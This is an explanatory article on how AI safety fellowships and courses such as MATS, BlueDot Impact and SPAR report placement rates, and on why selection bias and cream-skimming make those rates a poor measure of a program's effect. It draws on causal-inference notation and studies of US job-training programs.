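# Selection effects and cream-skimming in AI safety talent programs

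## What are AI safety talent programs, and what success do they report?

AI safety talent programs are courses, camps, workshops and fellowships that bring people into AI safety work or prepare them for it. This work covers technical research, policy, and the jobs that support both, all aimed at reducing risks from advanced AI such as misuse or a loss of human control. AI Safety Camp, probably the oldest program, dates from 2018, and most programs last less than six months. Fellowships nonetheless seem to have become the default way for researchers to enter the field, and several report that most of their alumni now work in it.

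### Types of program

Open courses take the most people. For example, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour online course that participants complete in six days or six weeks. For each unit, they read and write for two or three hours, then join about eight others in a two-hour video discussion with an AI safety expert. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. Its staff also identify promising participants and introduce them to hiring managers and fellowship organizers, and it offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who leave their jobs to enter the field. When a graduate finds a job, the coursework, an introduction or a grant may therefore be the reason.

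Bootcamps teach participants in one place over a few days. ML4Good runs free eight-day residential bootcamps, with one track for technical work and another for governance and strategy (ML4Good, 2026). AI Safety Camp is organized around projects. According to an assessment by Holton and Yagudin, which the camp's organizers commissioned, it connects people already interested in AI safety with a research mentor, and they form teams that work for a few weeks and write up their findings.

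SPAR offers part-time research under a mentor and is the largest research training program in the field. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, expected to accept well over 500 participants in its latest round. Kairos also funds and advises organizers of university AI safety groups through its Pathfinder program, and holds Global Challenges Project workshops for about 30 people each.

Full-time fellowships require the largest commitment. MATS, one of the most prestigious, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. LASR Labs, in London, takes 12 to 16 people at a time. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs a three-month fellowship in which early-career people and established professionals new to the subject work on a governance research project, according to its *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025). The Talos Fellowship prepares people for AI policy work in Europe.

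Many people go through more than one of these programs. BlueDot presents its technical course as preparation for MATS, SPAR, LASR Labs and other fellowships. Chris Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, compiled profiles of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships and found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. So someone who takes a BlueDot course, then does SPAR and then MATS before finding a job can be counted as a success by all three programs.

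### Size and funding in 2026

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate from research fellowships in 2026, even though many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Żurek's best guess is that the roughly 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships will add a few hundred more. BlueDot estimates that a few thousand people now work "to make AI go well". Given Clay's finding, some fellows are counted twice, but a single year's graduates would still expand the field by a large fraction, unless many of them already work in it or never find a place in it.

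Much of the programs' funding comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. In 2026 it gave Kairos $50 million for two years, which Kairos describes as one of the funder's largest commitments so far to building up the AI safety field. Other grants are far smaller. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* records one of $140,382 for the ML4Good bootcamps. AI Safety Camp runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and has never held a grant from a major funder, according to *Do AI safety talent programmes work* by Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), a program evaluation specialist. Thomas-Walters put total spending on talent programs so far at no less than $70 million. The true figure may be much higher, since BlueDot alone now reports having raised $71 million, though part of that pays for biosecurity courses and grants.

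### The headline claims

Programs advertise success rates ranging from a quarter of graduates to nine in ten alumni, but they do not all count the same thing.

| Program | Claim | What it counts | Out of how many | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 80% | Alumni from before 2025 who went on to work on AI safety | No number with the claim | MATS, as Żurek reports it |
| LASR Labs | 90% | Alumni who went on to work in AI safety or security | No number with the claim | Recruitment posts, according to Thomas-Walters |
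| Talos Fellowship | 70% | Alumni whom Talos counts as successes | 58 of 83 | A donation appeal, according to Thomas-Walters |
| BlueDot Impact | 25% | Graduates who "land impactful roles" within six months of a course | No number with the claim | Home page of BlueDot Impact |
| Kairos | About 80 people | Past participants who got full-time roles in core AI safety organizations | No number with the claim | Funding announcement by Kairos |

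MATS has published other figures, and they do not agree well. Among alumni who answered its 2024 survey, 49% were working on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) and another 29% were doing independent research. A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 responses. MATS broke down 106 of them by cohort and found that 83% to 100% of respondents in each cohort were at an AI safety organization, or roughly 95% overall. Yet the written summary under the same table gives a range of 50% to 80%, followed by a plus sign, so the 95% figure deserves little weight until someone reconciles the two. The table also places 94% of respondents from the latest cohort at an AI safety organization and 100% at a frontier lab (one of the companies that build the most advanced AI), so the categories must overlap heavily. MATS warns that successful and engaged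 alumni were more likely to reply, and it treats the survey as evidence about the upper bound of its impact.

BlueDot's 25% is even harder to interpret. The claim was still on its home page in November 2026, with no definition of an impactful role. In a 2025 job advertisement, BlueDot Impact wrote that around 1,000 of its roughly 5,000 graduates held high-impact jobs. On its 2026 course page, it reports twice as many people trained, but only "100s" now working on making AI go well. A quarter of 10,000 would be 2,500 people, which is hard to reconcile with a field of a few thousand. Presumably "impactful roles" include much more than AI safety jobs, or the 25% describes only some recent cohorts.

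BlueDot Impact has published a better figure for a single course, with a stated population and a method that outsiders could repeat. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers the 342 people who were offered places. Staff looked up each of them on LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs, and counted 123 graduates working more or less full-time on AI safety, a little over a third of the cohort.

Kairos also explains how it reached its count of 80. Its staff went through all their historical program data, had an AI agent search for people now in full-time AI safety roles, and then checked each person by hand against what they call a relatively high bar for which organizations count. They consider the count conservative, and an automated search probably does miss people. But the count doesn't show what share of participants now hold such roles. That share could be modest, since SPAR alone expected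 more than 500 participants in one round, though the latest participants have hardly had time to find jobs.

Thomas-Walters found that LASR Labs and Talos have published no impact report. Talos does give the two numbers behind its percentage. The best cross-check on the full-time fellowships is Clay's dataset, in which about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. Clay calls that result preliminary. Żurek thinks the share across all such fellowships is unlikely to be much above 80% and could be lower for several reasons, especially for short or remote programs. A figure of roughly 70% to 80% is believable for the selective full-time fellowships, but it would be a mistake to apply it to open courses.

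### Why a placement rate cannot show an effect

All but one of the claims in the table are placement rates. A placement rate is the share of a program's participants who later work in AI safety, however the program defines that. (Kairos gives the top half of the fraction only.) To know what the program achieved, one also needs the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without it. Some of them would have found AI safety jobs anyway, and their share of all participants is the baseline entry rate. The program effect is what remains:

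program effect = placement rate − baseline entry rate

A hypothetical fellowship that places 40 of its 50 fellows would advertise an 80% placement rate regardless of how many would have entered the field without it. If 35 of the 50 would have, the baseline entry rate is 70% and the fellowship's effect is 10 percentage points, or five people. If only 10 would have, the effect is 60 points, or 30 people.

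An evaluator can count placements by looking up past participants on LinkedIn. The baseline, which is how many of them would have been placed without the program, can't be observed. An evaluator has to estimate it, either from what happened to similar people who did not attend or from participants' own guesses.

Occasionally a program records part of the baseline at the start. BlueDot Impact judged from application forms that 18 of the 342 people it accepted to its 2022 course were already working on AI safety. A count of alumni in the field that ignored this would credit the course with jobs people already had. BlueDot reported the starting number alongside the final one, which makes its result more informative than a final percentage alone. The starting number still leaves out people who were about to enter the field.

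Thomas-Walters points out that to make the field larger, a placement must also fill a job that would not otherwise have gone to someone equally good.

### The 2026 audit of 17 programs

Thomas-Walters audited what 17 programs had published to learn how they evaluate their own impact. The programs were MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, PIBBSS, SPAR, Pathfinder, the Global Challenges Project, Kairos as an organization, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp, Apart Research, the Talos Fellowship, Astra, Anthropic Fellows, MARS, ERA Cambridge and the Horizon Fellowship. Thomas-Walters used AI to find and extract claims, then checked every figure against the live page. Thomas-Walters was new to AI safety, had no stake in any of the programs and had attended none.

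Of the 17:

- none had published a comparison group, a control group or a follow-up of rejected applicants;
- none had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort ran;
- one had published a full cost per outcome;
- two had published a response rate for the survey behind their outcome claims;
- two had published caveats about method alongside their headline figure.

Most importantly, no program reported a comparison group, so any published estimate of a program's baseline entry rate rested on participants' opinions. A program that doesn't fix its outcome in advance can choose whichever of "working in AI safety", "impactful roles" and "still involved" gives the best number. Without a response rate, a reader cannot tell whether a percentage describes most of the alumni or a few enthusiasts.

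The 17 entries are not 17 independent organizations, since four of them are Kairos and programs that Kairos runs. That hardly affects the zeros.

Thomas-Walters also noticed that the highest figures came from the least detailed documents. The 90% from LASR Labs and the 70% from Talos appeared only in recruiting or fundraising material, while programs that published full reports, such as MATS and ARENA, gave lower figures and discussed their limits. Several organizations, which the audit does not name, gave contradictory figures on different pages. Thomas-Walters attributed this to figures changing over time, not to malice.

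A more contentious finding was that better-funded programs seemed less rigorous. AI Safety Camp, with one of the smallest budgets, was the only program to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, including its least favorable estimate. The assessment was not fully independent, because the directors of Arb Research, the firm that carried it out, are alumni of the camp. Holton and Yagudin, who is one of those directors, disclose this but describe Holton's investigation as independent. MATS is an exception to the pattern, since it is well funded and Thomas-Walters ranked it among the most transparent programs.

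Ryan Kidd of MATS offered another explanation in reply. Kidd believed that AI Safety Camp had commissioned its assessment because its fundraising was going badly, and that programs with secure funding had less reason to commission one. If so, the pattern reflects incentives and is weak evidence of how carefully the better-funded programs think. Thomas-Walters was not trying to blame anyone, and acknowledged that people with no evaluation training and no spare time run most of these programs.

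### What changed after the audit

The audit prompted at least one organization, ML4Good, to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good was not among the 17. It reported its survey response rate, tried to account for people who did not answer, gave a full cost per outcome, and put caveats beside the headline figure. It had set its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before the cohorts ran. It had no comparison group but said it would aim for one with its next cohort.

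Kidd's reply also affects how to interpret the zeros. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in great detail several times but has never made the investigations public. Kidd expected that the funder had done the same for its other large grantees, and doubted that an independent evaluator would necessarily do better, because the expertise needed to judge AI safety work is scarce. MATS was also working on its own updated impact analysis.

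The audit shows what the public can see, and a funder may know more, though how much more is uncertain. Another commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit objected that a grantmaker's job is to pick the best grants on offer, which is different from measuring what a program changed. Even a long and careful investigation could take the placement rate as its starting point. Thomas-Walters welcomed the news of the internal work and asked for it to be published. While it stays private, people outside Coefficient Giving cannot tell whether any of it compares participants with similar people who did not attend.

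## How can a program place most of its alumni and still change few careers?

A program can do this by mostly admitting people who would have entered the field without it. Statisticians' standard notation for analyzing such cases also shows what goes wrong when an evaluator compares participants with people who did not attend.

### Two outcomes for each person

The notation gives each person two potential outcomes, Y1 with the program and Y0 without it. For a talent program, each outcome can be 1 if the person is working in AI safety on a chosen date and 0 if not. The program's effect on that person is Y1 − Y0. Jerzy Neyman devised the notation in 1923 and Donald Rubin did the most to spread it, according to *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, a textbook chapter by the economist Scott Cunningham.

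Since each outcome has two possible values, there are four kinds of participant:

- people who enter the field either way (Y1 = 1, Y0 = 1);
- people who enter only because of the program, which is conversion (Y1 = 1, Y0 = 0);
- people who never enter (Y1 = 0, Y0 = 0);
- people whom the program keeps out (Y1 = 0, Y0 = 1).

A fellow of the last kind could, for example, hate the research and give up on a field they would otherwise have joined. The loss can also be temporary. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *A Formal Model of a Performance Incentive System*, point out that job training can lower employment at first if it leads people into further schooling, and a fellowship that sends someone to do a PhD could have the same effect. A placement rate counts the first two kinds together, although the program made a difference only to the second.

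The baseline entry rate can't be observed because once someone has attended a fellowship, the career they would have had without it never happens, and collecting more data can't recover it. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

### Splitting a gap into effect and bias

Suppose an evaluator compares the people a program admitted with the applicants it rejected, and that everyone admitted attends. Write E[Y1 | admitted] for the average of Y1 among admitted people. Because each outcome is 0 or 1, this average is simply the share who enter the field. The evaluator sees Y1 for the admitted group and Y0 for everyone else, so

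observed gap = E[Y1 | admitted] − E[Y0 | not admitted]

The next step is to subtract E[Y0 | admitted], which is the baseline entry rate, and add it back. The total stays the same, but the terms now fall into two groups:

observed gap = (E[Y1 | admitted] − E[Y0 | admitted]) + (E[Y0 | admitted] − E[Y0 | not admitted])

The first bracket is the program effect, which is the placement rate minus the baseline entry rate. The second is selection bias, which is the difference that would have existed between the two groups if the program had never run.

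The equation holds for any program and needs no assumptions, but it can't be solved from the data alone because E[Y0 | admitted] appears in both brackets and nobody observes it. A gap of 40 percentage points could be all effect, all bias or any mixture of the two.

Selection bias can also make a program look less effective than it is. *The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter by Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, gives the example of a 2005 US survey in which people rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 7,774 people who had spent a night in hospital during the previous year averaged 2.79, while the 90,049 others averaged 2.07. The likelier explanation is that sick people go to hospital, not that hospitals make people sicker, and this selection could hide a real benefit from treatment. Talent programs probably have the opposite problem, since people already heading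 for AI safety have the most reason to apply.

### Two hypothetical programs

Consider two programs with 100 participants each, neither of which keeps anyone out of the field.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Would enter anyway | 70 | 5 |
| Converted | 10 | 25 |
| Never enter | 20 | 70 |
| Placement rate | 80% | 30% |
| Baseline entry rate | 70% | 5% |
| Program effect | 10 points | 25 points |

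Program A has a much higher placement rate, but Program B brings two and a half times as many new people into the field. Only one in eight of A's placements depended on the program, compared with five in six of B's.

Program A's effect is small because of who took part, and its training need not be worse than Program B's. Only 30 of its participants would not have entered the field without it, and it converted a third of them. Program B had 95 such participants and converted about a quarter. A program's effect can never exceed 100% minus its baseline entry rate, so even perfect training could not have given Program A an effect above 30 points.

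Now suppose that 40% of the applicants A rejected enter the field. The gap between A's participants and its rejected applicants is 80 − 40 = 40 points, of which 10 are the program's effect and 30 are selection bias (70 − 40). An evaluator who treated the whole gap as the effect would overstate it fourfold. If 2% of B's rejected applicants enter the field, B's gap is 28 points, of which 25 are effect and 3 are bias. Comparing participants with rejected applicants therefore gives estimates closer to the true effects than placement rates do, but it still ranks A first, by 40 points to 28.

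The amount of bias depends on the comparison group. If the evaluator instead compared A's participants with computer science graduates in general, and 1% of those graduates went into AI safety, the gap would be 79 points and the bias 69. Rejected applicants are a better comparison because they also heard of the program and wanted to attend. The remaining bias comes mostly from the admissions process.

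The measured effect also depends on when the evaluator counts. Suppose that, of the 70 people in Program A who would have entered the field anyway, 30 would have taken three years without the program but enter within one year with it. After one year, the baseline entry rate is 40% and the effect is 40 points. After three years, the baseline is 70% and the effect is 10 points. Both results are correct, but the first includes 30 people who would have entered later without the program. The placement rate is 80% on both dates, so it cannot distinguish people who entered sooner from people who would not otherwise have entered, as Thomas-Walters notes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*.

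BlueDot Impact's 2022 alignment course shows a similar contrast, if BlueDot's estimate is right. BlueDot found 123 graduates working on AI safety after the course, 105 of them new to the field. From survey answers and the career plans people had stated in 2022, it estimated that 20 of these newcomers would not have been in the field without the course. It described the other 85 as people whose impact the course had accelerated. On these figures, the course converted about 6% of the people it accepted. *2022 AI alignment course*, a forum page about the same results, gives a cost of £440 per student, which comes to around £1,400 per newcomer but £7,500 per person converted. The estimate of 20 rests partly on participants' beliefs about what they would have done without the course, so the true cost per conversion could be much higher or lower.

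### Where selection enters

Participants can come to differ from other people at several stages. Heckman and Smith (2011), in *Do the Determinants of Program Participation Data Provide Evidence of Cream Skimming?*, split entry to a US job training program into eligibility, awareness, application, acceptance and enrollment. Few talent programs have legal eligibility rules like those of a government scheme, so four stages are enough to describe who takes part:

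chance of taking part = chance of hearing of the program × chance of applying, having heard × chance of admission, having applied × chance of accepting and finishing, once admitted

Because the chances multiply, differences at the early stages compound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students are already set on working in AI safety. Among these 100, 80% hear of a program and half of those apply, making 40 applicants. Among the other 900, 20% hear of it and a tenth of those apply, making 18. Committed people are 10% of the students but 69% of the applicants, before the program has selected anyone. Even if it then chose participants at random, its baseline entry rate would be close to Program A's, assuming that all the committed students would have entered the field without the program.

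Admission can add to this. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the program asked applicants for its summer 2026 cohort which AI safety courses, programs and organizations they had been involved with, and for how long. Applicants with a long record are presumably more likely to enter the field anyway, so any weight reviewers gave to these answers would tend to raise the share of participants who would have entered it without the program.

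The fourth stage can instead lower the baseline. Ryan Kidd of MATS argued in a reply to Thomas-Walters that the best candidates would take a full-time AI safety job over a fellowship if they could get one. If so, some of the people with the surest prospects turn down their places, and the baseline is lower among those who attend than among those admitted. When people drop out because they have lost interest, the baseline rises among those who finish.

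People can easily blame staff preferences for a gap in participation that arose at an earlier stage. Heckman and Smith studied a program under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), which served about a million disadvantaged people a year until a successor replaced it in 1998. Women with more than 15 years of schooling were less likely to take part than women with 12. The eligibility rules, which mostly required a low income, accounted for 65% of the difference, lower awareness of the program among the better-educated women accounted for 49%, and enrollment accounted for 13%. These add up to more than 100% because the better-educated women were slightly more likely to get from awareness to acceptance, which offset 27%.

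Even that advantage at acceptance doesn't show that staff favored educated women. The data combined the decision to apply with the decision to accept, and Heckman and Smith caution that people with good prospects may take part more often for their own reasons, such as stronger motivation. Staff also can't be responsible for differences that arise before they have any influence. Similarly, if a fellowship is full of people who had long planned to work in AI safety, an outsider can't tell how much its admissions team contributed to that without data on who heard of the program and who applied.

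Two more stages come after the program ends, when staff try to trace alumni and then ask them to complete a survey. These stages don't change who took part, but they can distort the reported placement rate. If Program A heard back mainly from successful alumni and therefore reported a 90% placement rate, the gap with its rejected applicants would grow to 50 points, of which 10 would come from the program's effect, 30 from selection bias and 10 from missing replies. MATS acknowledges this kind of bias in its own alumni survey.

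Organizations can exploit these stages when money depends on the result. In the JTPA program, only enrolled people counted toward a training center's measured performance. Heckman and colleagues recount that in the program's early years, some centers therefore helped people but delayed formally enrolling them until their job prospects looked good. Centers also seem to have chosen whom to telephone for follow-up surveys, until the government set minimum response rates and later switched to administrative records.

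### When cream-skimming does harm

Cream-skimming means admitting people by their expected outcome after the program, Y1, instead of their expected gain from it, Y1 − Y0. Some writers define it as choosing people who would have done well without the program, which means selecting on Y0. Heckman and colleagues found earlier work vague on this point and settled on Y1, because selecting on Y1 improves a program's results. The choice of definition may make little practical difference. In the JTPA data, outcomes varied mainly because of differences people brought with them, and the program's effects varied much less, so people with a high Y1 tended to have a high Y0 as well.

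Their model describes a training center that is rewarded when its participants earn well soon after leaving. Such a center has reason to prefer someone it would only help find a well-paid job a week or two sooner over someone it would start on a two-year vocational course. A funder that judged fellowships by placements after six months would create much the same incentive to favor applicants who are about to get an offer over those who need several more years of study. Funders understandably use such measures because estimating effects takes years, costs more and leads to disputes about method.

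Whether cream-skimming does harm depends on whether the applicants most likely to enter the field are also the ones the program helps most. Suppose a program has 100 places and 200 applicants: 100 insiders, who already know people in the field, and 100 newcomers. For three possible cases, the table shows each group's chance of entering the field without the program, then with it.

| How gains relate to outcomes | Insiders | Newcomers | Effect of admitting insiders | Effect of admitting newcomers |
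|---|---|---|---|---|
| They rise together | 60% → 90% | 10% → 20% | 30 points | 10 points |
| Gains are equal | 70% → 90% | 10% → 30% | 20 points | 20 points |
| They run opposite | 80% → 90% | 10% → 40% | 10 points | 30 points |

A program that admits by expected outcome always takes the insiders. If people with better expected outcomes also gain more from the program, this is the best choice for the field. If everyone gains equally, a case Heckman and colleagues regard as unrealistic, the choice doesn't affect the total, but newcomers lose out, which they count as a loss of fairness. If people with better expected outcomes gain less, the program gives up 20 conversions. Heckman and colleagues also consider the case where gains are unrelated to what would have happened without the program. The program sacrifices some gain there too, because it passes over people it could help a lot in favor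 of people who will do well regardless.

The placement rate is 90% in all three rows, so it can't show whether a program is making the best possible choice of whom to admit or the worst. Admitting newcomers would lower the rate, even in the row where doing so triples the program's effect.

When the outcome is whether someone enters the field, the people most likely to enter have little room to gain from a program. Someone with a 95% chance of entering anyway can gain at most 5 percentage points. *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?* (2022) presents a simple model in which people near the borderline gain the most, which suggests prioritizing those whose baseline chance is closest to 50%. Results from a large experiment with reminders to students (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, 2023) also favored students with a middling baseline chance, though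 a text message about financial aid is very different from a research fellowship.

Even an admissions team that wants to select by gain may struggle to do it. Heckman and colleagues cite a study by Bell and Orr in which caseworkers predicted people's outcomes reasonably well but were poor at predicting how much a training program would help them. This is because staff can eventually check a predicted outcome against what a participant went on to do, but they never see the gain. A team could end up cream-skimming simply because it selects on likely outcomes, which it can judge better than gains.

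Selection bias can occur without cream-skimming. BlueDot's 2022 course accepted 342 of 450 applicants, so its staff had little room to select the most promising. But Jamie Bernardi, who ran the course, wrote in *How educational courses help build fields* (2024) that people take a course because the topic already interests them, and that its organizers will therefore never know which later steps it caused. Even if the course had accepted everyone, its participants would have been more likely than the public to enter the field without it. Accepting everyone would also have left no rejected applicants to compare them with.

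Selecting applicants purely by how much they would gain would not remove the bias either. Cunningham imagines a perfect doctor who knows how long each of ten patients would live with and without a ventilator, and gives one only to the five it would help. Those five gain 4.4 years on average, but they still live an average of 7 years, compared with 7.4 for the other five, who were healthier to begin with. Comparing the two groups therefore makes the ventilator look slightly harmful. The same could happen to a fellowship that admitted only people who would not enter the field without it. If it placed 60% of them, the program would have caused all of those placements. But its rejected applicants would include everyone who was going to enter anyway, and if 70% of the rejected applicants entered the field, the fellowship would appear to have reduced its participants' chances by 10 points.

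## Whom do the programs attract and admit?

Selective fellowships draw many applicants who already follow AI safety, and they tend to admit those with research credentials and contacts in the field. But few of the people they admit have already done another fellowship. Even MATS, which has studied its own admissions closely, can only weakly predict which applicants will impress their mentors.

### How people find the programs

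Programs recruit partly in places where people already care about AI risk. MATS advertised its autumn 2026 fellowship on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where AI risk is a major topic. Pivotal advertised its nine-week London research fellowship there too. Pivotal also pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends someone it accepts, which probably brings in friends and colleagues of people who are already involved.

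Programs also advertise more widely. MATS's *Apply by Jun. 7* (2026) went out on a mailing list for researchers in discrete mathematics and algorithms, and Pivotal has advertised through Harvard's careers service. It is unclear how many applicants each channel brings in. In an older post about the growth of the field, MATS admitted that it had relied on the AI safety community to reach senior researchers, and that this didn't seem to be working.

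Programs also refer applicants to one another. MATS advises prospective applicants to join a research program such as SPAR, take a BlueDot course or work through the curriculum of ARENA, a machine learning bootcamp. A past applicant collected rejection letters from 20 organizations for *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) and found that almost half recommended BlueDot. Applicants who follow this advice will have a longer record in AI safety when they reapply.

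Long applications put off people with only a mild interest. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, reported spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS: four on the general form, 13 on questions from individual mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. Few people would spend that long unless they already wanted to work in the field. Pivotal has shortened its application for this reason. Its main form should now take most people less than an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor they choose.

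### How few get in

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone, but 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 figure counts everyone who completed the first stage; among those who completed every stage, the rate was about 7%. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 126 of 2,203 applicants, or 5.7%, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Pivotal typically accepts around 3% and says similar programs accept 1% to 5%. BlueDot's 2022 alignment course accepted about three-quarters of its applicants. A low acceptance rate gives a program more room to select, but doesn't indicate which applicants it favors.

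Żurek reports in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that many research fellowships accept fewer participants than they have room for, and that at least a few governance fellowships do the same despite receiving plenty of applications. Żurek tentatively suggests, based on unpublished research, that too few governance applicants meet the basic requirements. If so, these programs could admit some of the people they now reject without displacing stronger applicants, though they would need more money and mentors' time.

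### What the programs look for

MATS says it selects for commitment to AI alignment, security and governance, "not merely a general career in AI". It also looks for a record of relevant research or technical work and credible references. MATS staff have defended the emphasis on motivation partly by arguing that less committed applicants might use the training to make AI more capable instead of safer.

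For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS asked all applicants to write two long answers, name two referees and take a 20-minute reasoning test. People applying to do experimental research could also have to take a coding assessment of three to five hours. Those who got through then applied to "streams", each with one or more mentors who shared a research agenda. Mentors interviewed applicants, set work tests and ranked the people they wanted, and MATS matched these rankings with the applicants' preferences. Pivotal's process is similar, with a video interview, a task set by the mentor and a personal interview. Pivotal says that a strong match with a particular mentor can often matter more than an applicant's overall background.

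Mentors therefore decide who is admitted. MATS describes a "chain of trust" in which advisors choose mentors and mentors choose fellows. Many mentors work at organizations that hire AI safety researchers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Choosing a fellow is rather like choosing a junior colleague, so someone who impresses a mentor enough to be admitted might well have impressed an employer too.

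### Who got through at MATS

The most detailed evidence comes from MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses dated May 10, 2026. They cover cohorts 6.0 to 10.0, the last being summer 2026. They have no byline, but someone at MATS evidently produced them, since they use internal application records. A mention of "Sanyu-side" labeling suggests that the program manager who runs the application process, described in MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar*, was involved. A note that a software bug had been "Saved to project memory" suggests that an AI agent did much of the work. The written conclusions sometimes contradict the tables, which are safer to rely on.

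In summer 2026, MATS first used a language model to screen out the weakest 10% of applicants. It then gave people applying for experimental research a composite score, weighted 50% on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills. It multiplied the research part by 1 if an applicant's experience was directly relevant to the chosen streams, 0.85 if adjacent and 0.6 if distant. A strong researcher from a distant field could therefore lose a fifth of the total score. GovAI's fellowship is more open in this respect, since it takes some established professionals who are new to its subject.

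Across all tracks, 804 people reached the mentors, who ranked 189 of them as people they might take. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* mentions 14 applicants who had failed the central scoring but had trained with Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs a separate admissions process. Mentors still ranked eight of them, mostly through that process.

The table compares each measure's relationship to selection with its relationship to the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows, on a scale of roughly 1 to 10. The selection figures are for summer 2026, except those for the coding test. The ratings come from earlier cohorts because summer 2026 fellows had not yet been rated.

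| Measure | Link with selection | Link with mentors' later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of AI risks | Mentors ranked 15.1% of the top-scoring fifth and 3.8% of the bottom fifth | Not available |
| Earlier application to MATS | 15.2% of returning applicants, 6.2% of first-timers | Not available |
| Referee at an AI safety organization | 19.6% with one, 7.2% without | 0.33 points higher |
| Academic referee in AI or machine learning | 11.3% with one, 7.1% without | 0.49 points lower |
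| Coding test | Predicted admission fairly well in three cohorts | Correlation between −0.18 and +0.02 |

MATS scored the risk question by how closely each applicant's ordering of AI risks matched a reference ordering. The top-scoring fifth of applicants made up about a third of those whom mentors ranked. A high score may reflect sincere concern or just familiarity with what people in the field worry about. Either way, the scoring favors applicants who have already spent time on the subject.

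Applicants with contacts in the field were also more likely to advance. According to counts in MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, people with a referee at an AI safety organization made up 11% of applicants but 26% of those whom mentors ranked. Part of this gap arises because applicants whom MATS rejected early often had not supplied referees. Among those who reached the mentors, having such a referee was still linked to being ranked, but more weakly. MATS recommends showing mentors this information more prominently, as an easy way to answer "is this person in the field?" Doing so would probably raise the share of fellows who would have entered the field anyway.

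Persistence may be an even clearer sign of commitment. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, returning applicants made up about a quarter of all applicants but nearly half of those whom mentors ranked. MATS attributes most of this advantage to the stages before mentor review, but its figures suggest that the mentors' choices contributed at least as much. In experimental research, mentors ranked 26% of the returning applicants who reached them and only 15% of the first-timers. Returning applicants may have improved between applications, or the weaker ones may not have tried again.

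The amount of past involvement in AI safety did little to predict which applicants succeeded. MATS measured this with a statistic called AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The number of kinds of AI safety activity that applicants listed had an AUC of 0.53 and the length of their involvement had 0.60, compared with 0.82 for the composite score. MATS points out that a simple count gives a serious project the same weight as a superficial course, so it may be a poor measure of commitment.

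### Do most fellows come from outside?

Clay's dataset seems at first to contradict this picture of insiders. Of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 80 (12.4%) had done another fellowship beforehand and 72 (11.1%) did one afterwards. Thirteen people must be in both groups, since 139 had done another fellowship at all. At MATS, 15.1% had done one before and 6.9% did one after. At ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, the order was reversed, with 9.5% before and 20.2% after, so Clay suggests that ERA feeds people into other programs. (Thomas-Walters dates Clay's post to January 2024, but it is probably later. It includes 67 alumni of Pivotal, which by a rough count had trained that many only by the end of 2024.)

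Clay infers that fellowships mostly take people from outside the "standard fellowship stream". This is a fair reading of the 12.4% figure, and it counts against the idea that the programs mainly admit one another's graduates. Taking mostly newcomers would also leave more room for conversion than taking mostly repeat fellows.

But someone new to fellowships may already have taken an open course on AI safety, run a university group or done research on the subject. The MATS data suggest that such experience is common. In summer 2026, 56% of applicants gave a usable answer when MATS asked how long they had been involved in AI safety, although some of those answers may have been close to zero. In a sample of 86 fellows from the previous cohort, 32 (37%) had a referee at an AI safety organization. That is more than twice the share of MATS alumni whom Clay found to have done an earlier fellowship.

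Clay's figures are probably also too low, because people leave things off their online profiles and recent alumni have had little time to do a second fellowship. Clay finds it surprising that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another program after one that should have prepared them for a job, but some people may need six months of training and funding to change careers when others need three. Clay's data support the claim that most fellows are on their first fellowship, but don't show that most are new to the field.

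### How well can programs predict performance?

A coding test can help decide who gets into a program without predicting how well they do there. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers three cohorts that took the same commercial test. Scores predicted admission with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.78, but fellows with higher scores did not get better ratings from their mentors. MATS concludes that it should drop the test or give it less weight.

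That conclusion may go too far, because MATS has ratings only for people it admitted. Most applicants with very low scores never got in, so nobody knows how they would have done. Because of this problem, known as range restriction, a test can separate good candidates from bad ones among all applicants and still look useless among those admitted. Selection can also produce a misleading negative correlation. If mentors accept weak coders only when they are exceptional in some other way, the strong coders in a cohort will tend to look worse on other qualities. This could explain why fellows with better coding scores got somewhat lower ratings for "mission alignment" in all three cohorts.

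Range restriction also affects the composite score. Its AUC was 0.82 among all applicants for experimental research but 0.68 among those who reached the mentors. The first figure is higher partly because the score itself determined who reached the mentors. Among 87 applicants who later took a work test designed by Anthropic, the score had almost no correlation with the test result (0.05, 95% interval −0.17 to 0.26).

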